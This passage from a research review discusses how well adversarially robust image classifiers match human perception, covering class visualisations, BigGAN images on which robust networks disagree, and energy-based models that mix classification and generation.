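Twenty-five people sorted the pictures into 12 categories. Pictures made only by maximising a class score of the robust ResNet-50 were about as easy to classify as natural photographs. With the new search, people recognised pictures from the robust network more easily than those from the standard one at every depth, but the gap narrowed in deeper layers. The robust network's pictures became harder to recognise as the search moved from pixels to deep layers, while the standard network's most recognisable pictures came from the late layer.

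This suggests that ℓ2 training mainly aligns a network with people on low-level changes. Tausani and colleagues did not see the same decline in an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50, but in that test they used other networks as observers instead of people. They also made every picture with a pretrained image generator, which supplies some of the natural appearance for both kinds of network.

### Pictures on which robust classifiers disagree

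People may recognise an object that a network has drawn without dividing pictures into categories at the same places as the network. Reznik and colleagues tested these boundaries using pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree. They took four classifiers trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and searched through the inputs of a BigGAN generator for pictures that one network would label "lion", for instance, and another "race car".

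They made 1,008 such pictures from eight classes. Sixty people took part, with ten choosing between the two labels for each picture. On the pictures designed around it, each classifier agreed with people only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other viewers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. The classifiers' agreement with people stayed near 50% even on pictures where all ten people gave the same answer.

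The average agreement over the four networks had to be about 50%, because the two networks compared on each picture always disagree, and a person who must choose one of their two labels agrees with exactly one of them. One network could still have been much closer to people than the others, but the experiment did not show this. According to a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network with human-like boundaries would have scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

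Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, provide better evidence of a general gap between classifiers and people. On average, they agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Neither a classifier's accuracy nor its robustness predicted how closely it agreed with people.

These pictures were designed to be hard, so agreement on ordinary photographs should be higher. The experiment included no standard networks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training brought the boundaries closer to human ones. Earlier work that Reznik and colleagues cite suggests that it does to some extent. On simpler, low-resolution pictures, people usually agreed with the robust network when it disagreed with a standard one.

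Reznik and colleagues suggest that a network which also models how pictures are distributed might do better on pictures far from the training photographs.

### Mixing classification and generation

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied how much a network learns about the pictures themselves while keeping its architecture and data the same. They used the energy-based classifiers of Grathwohl and colleagues and trained them to increase

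(1 − α) log p(y | x) + α c log p(x)

The first term rewards correct labels, and the second rewards a good model of the pictures. The factor c keeps the gradients of the two terms at a similar size. Eleven values of α ranged from 0 (pure classification) to 1 (pure generation).

The researchers compared the networks with existing human data from six sources. The best α in the table is the value at which a network came closest to the human data.

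| Human data | Best α |
|---|---|
| Which of two distorted patches looks more like the original | 0.6 |
| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| How people's labels for a picture spread over the classes | 0.8 |
| Which altered photographs people misclassify | About 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Whether people go by shape or texture when the two conflict | About 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Which parts of a photograph people find informative | 0.3 |

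Pure classification and pure generation never came first. This alone is weak evidence, because nine of the eleven values are intermediate, so if the best value were random each time, all six would be intermediate with a probability of about 30%. The clustering of four results around 0.5 and 0.6 is more convincing.

Pure generation is also at a disadvantage because it never trains the network's class outputs, so a poor result on a test that uses those outputs is weak evidence about its features. In the shape test, reliance on shape rose steadily with α, but Chang Ortega and colleagues leave the purely generative network out of part of that analysis as unreliable. The gloss test is fairer because the researchers fitted a separate classifier to that network's features. In that test, pure classification matched people better than pure generation did, and an even mixture matched them best.

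None of these networks was trained adversarially, so the results don't show what a generative loss would add to a robust classifier. Yin and colleagues combined adversarial training with a generative loss, but they measured sample quality and did not ask people to judge the pictures. The six benchmarks don't test generated class images either.

In experiments on robust classifiers, "aligned with human concepts" therefore means only that when gradient steps move a picture toward a class, people tend to recognise that class, at least when they choose from a list of nine to sixteen familiar categories. This can hold even if the network also assigns to the class many pictures that people would call something else or nothing at all, because a walk toward "dog" only has to reach one picture that both people and the network classify as a dog. Agreement about every picture is a much stronger requirement,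 and the late metamers and the disputed BigGAN pictures show that current robust classifiers don't meet it.
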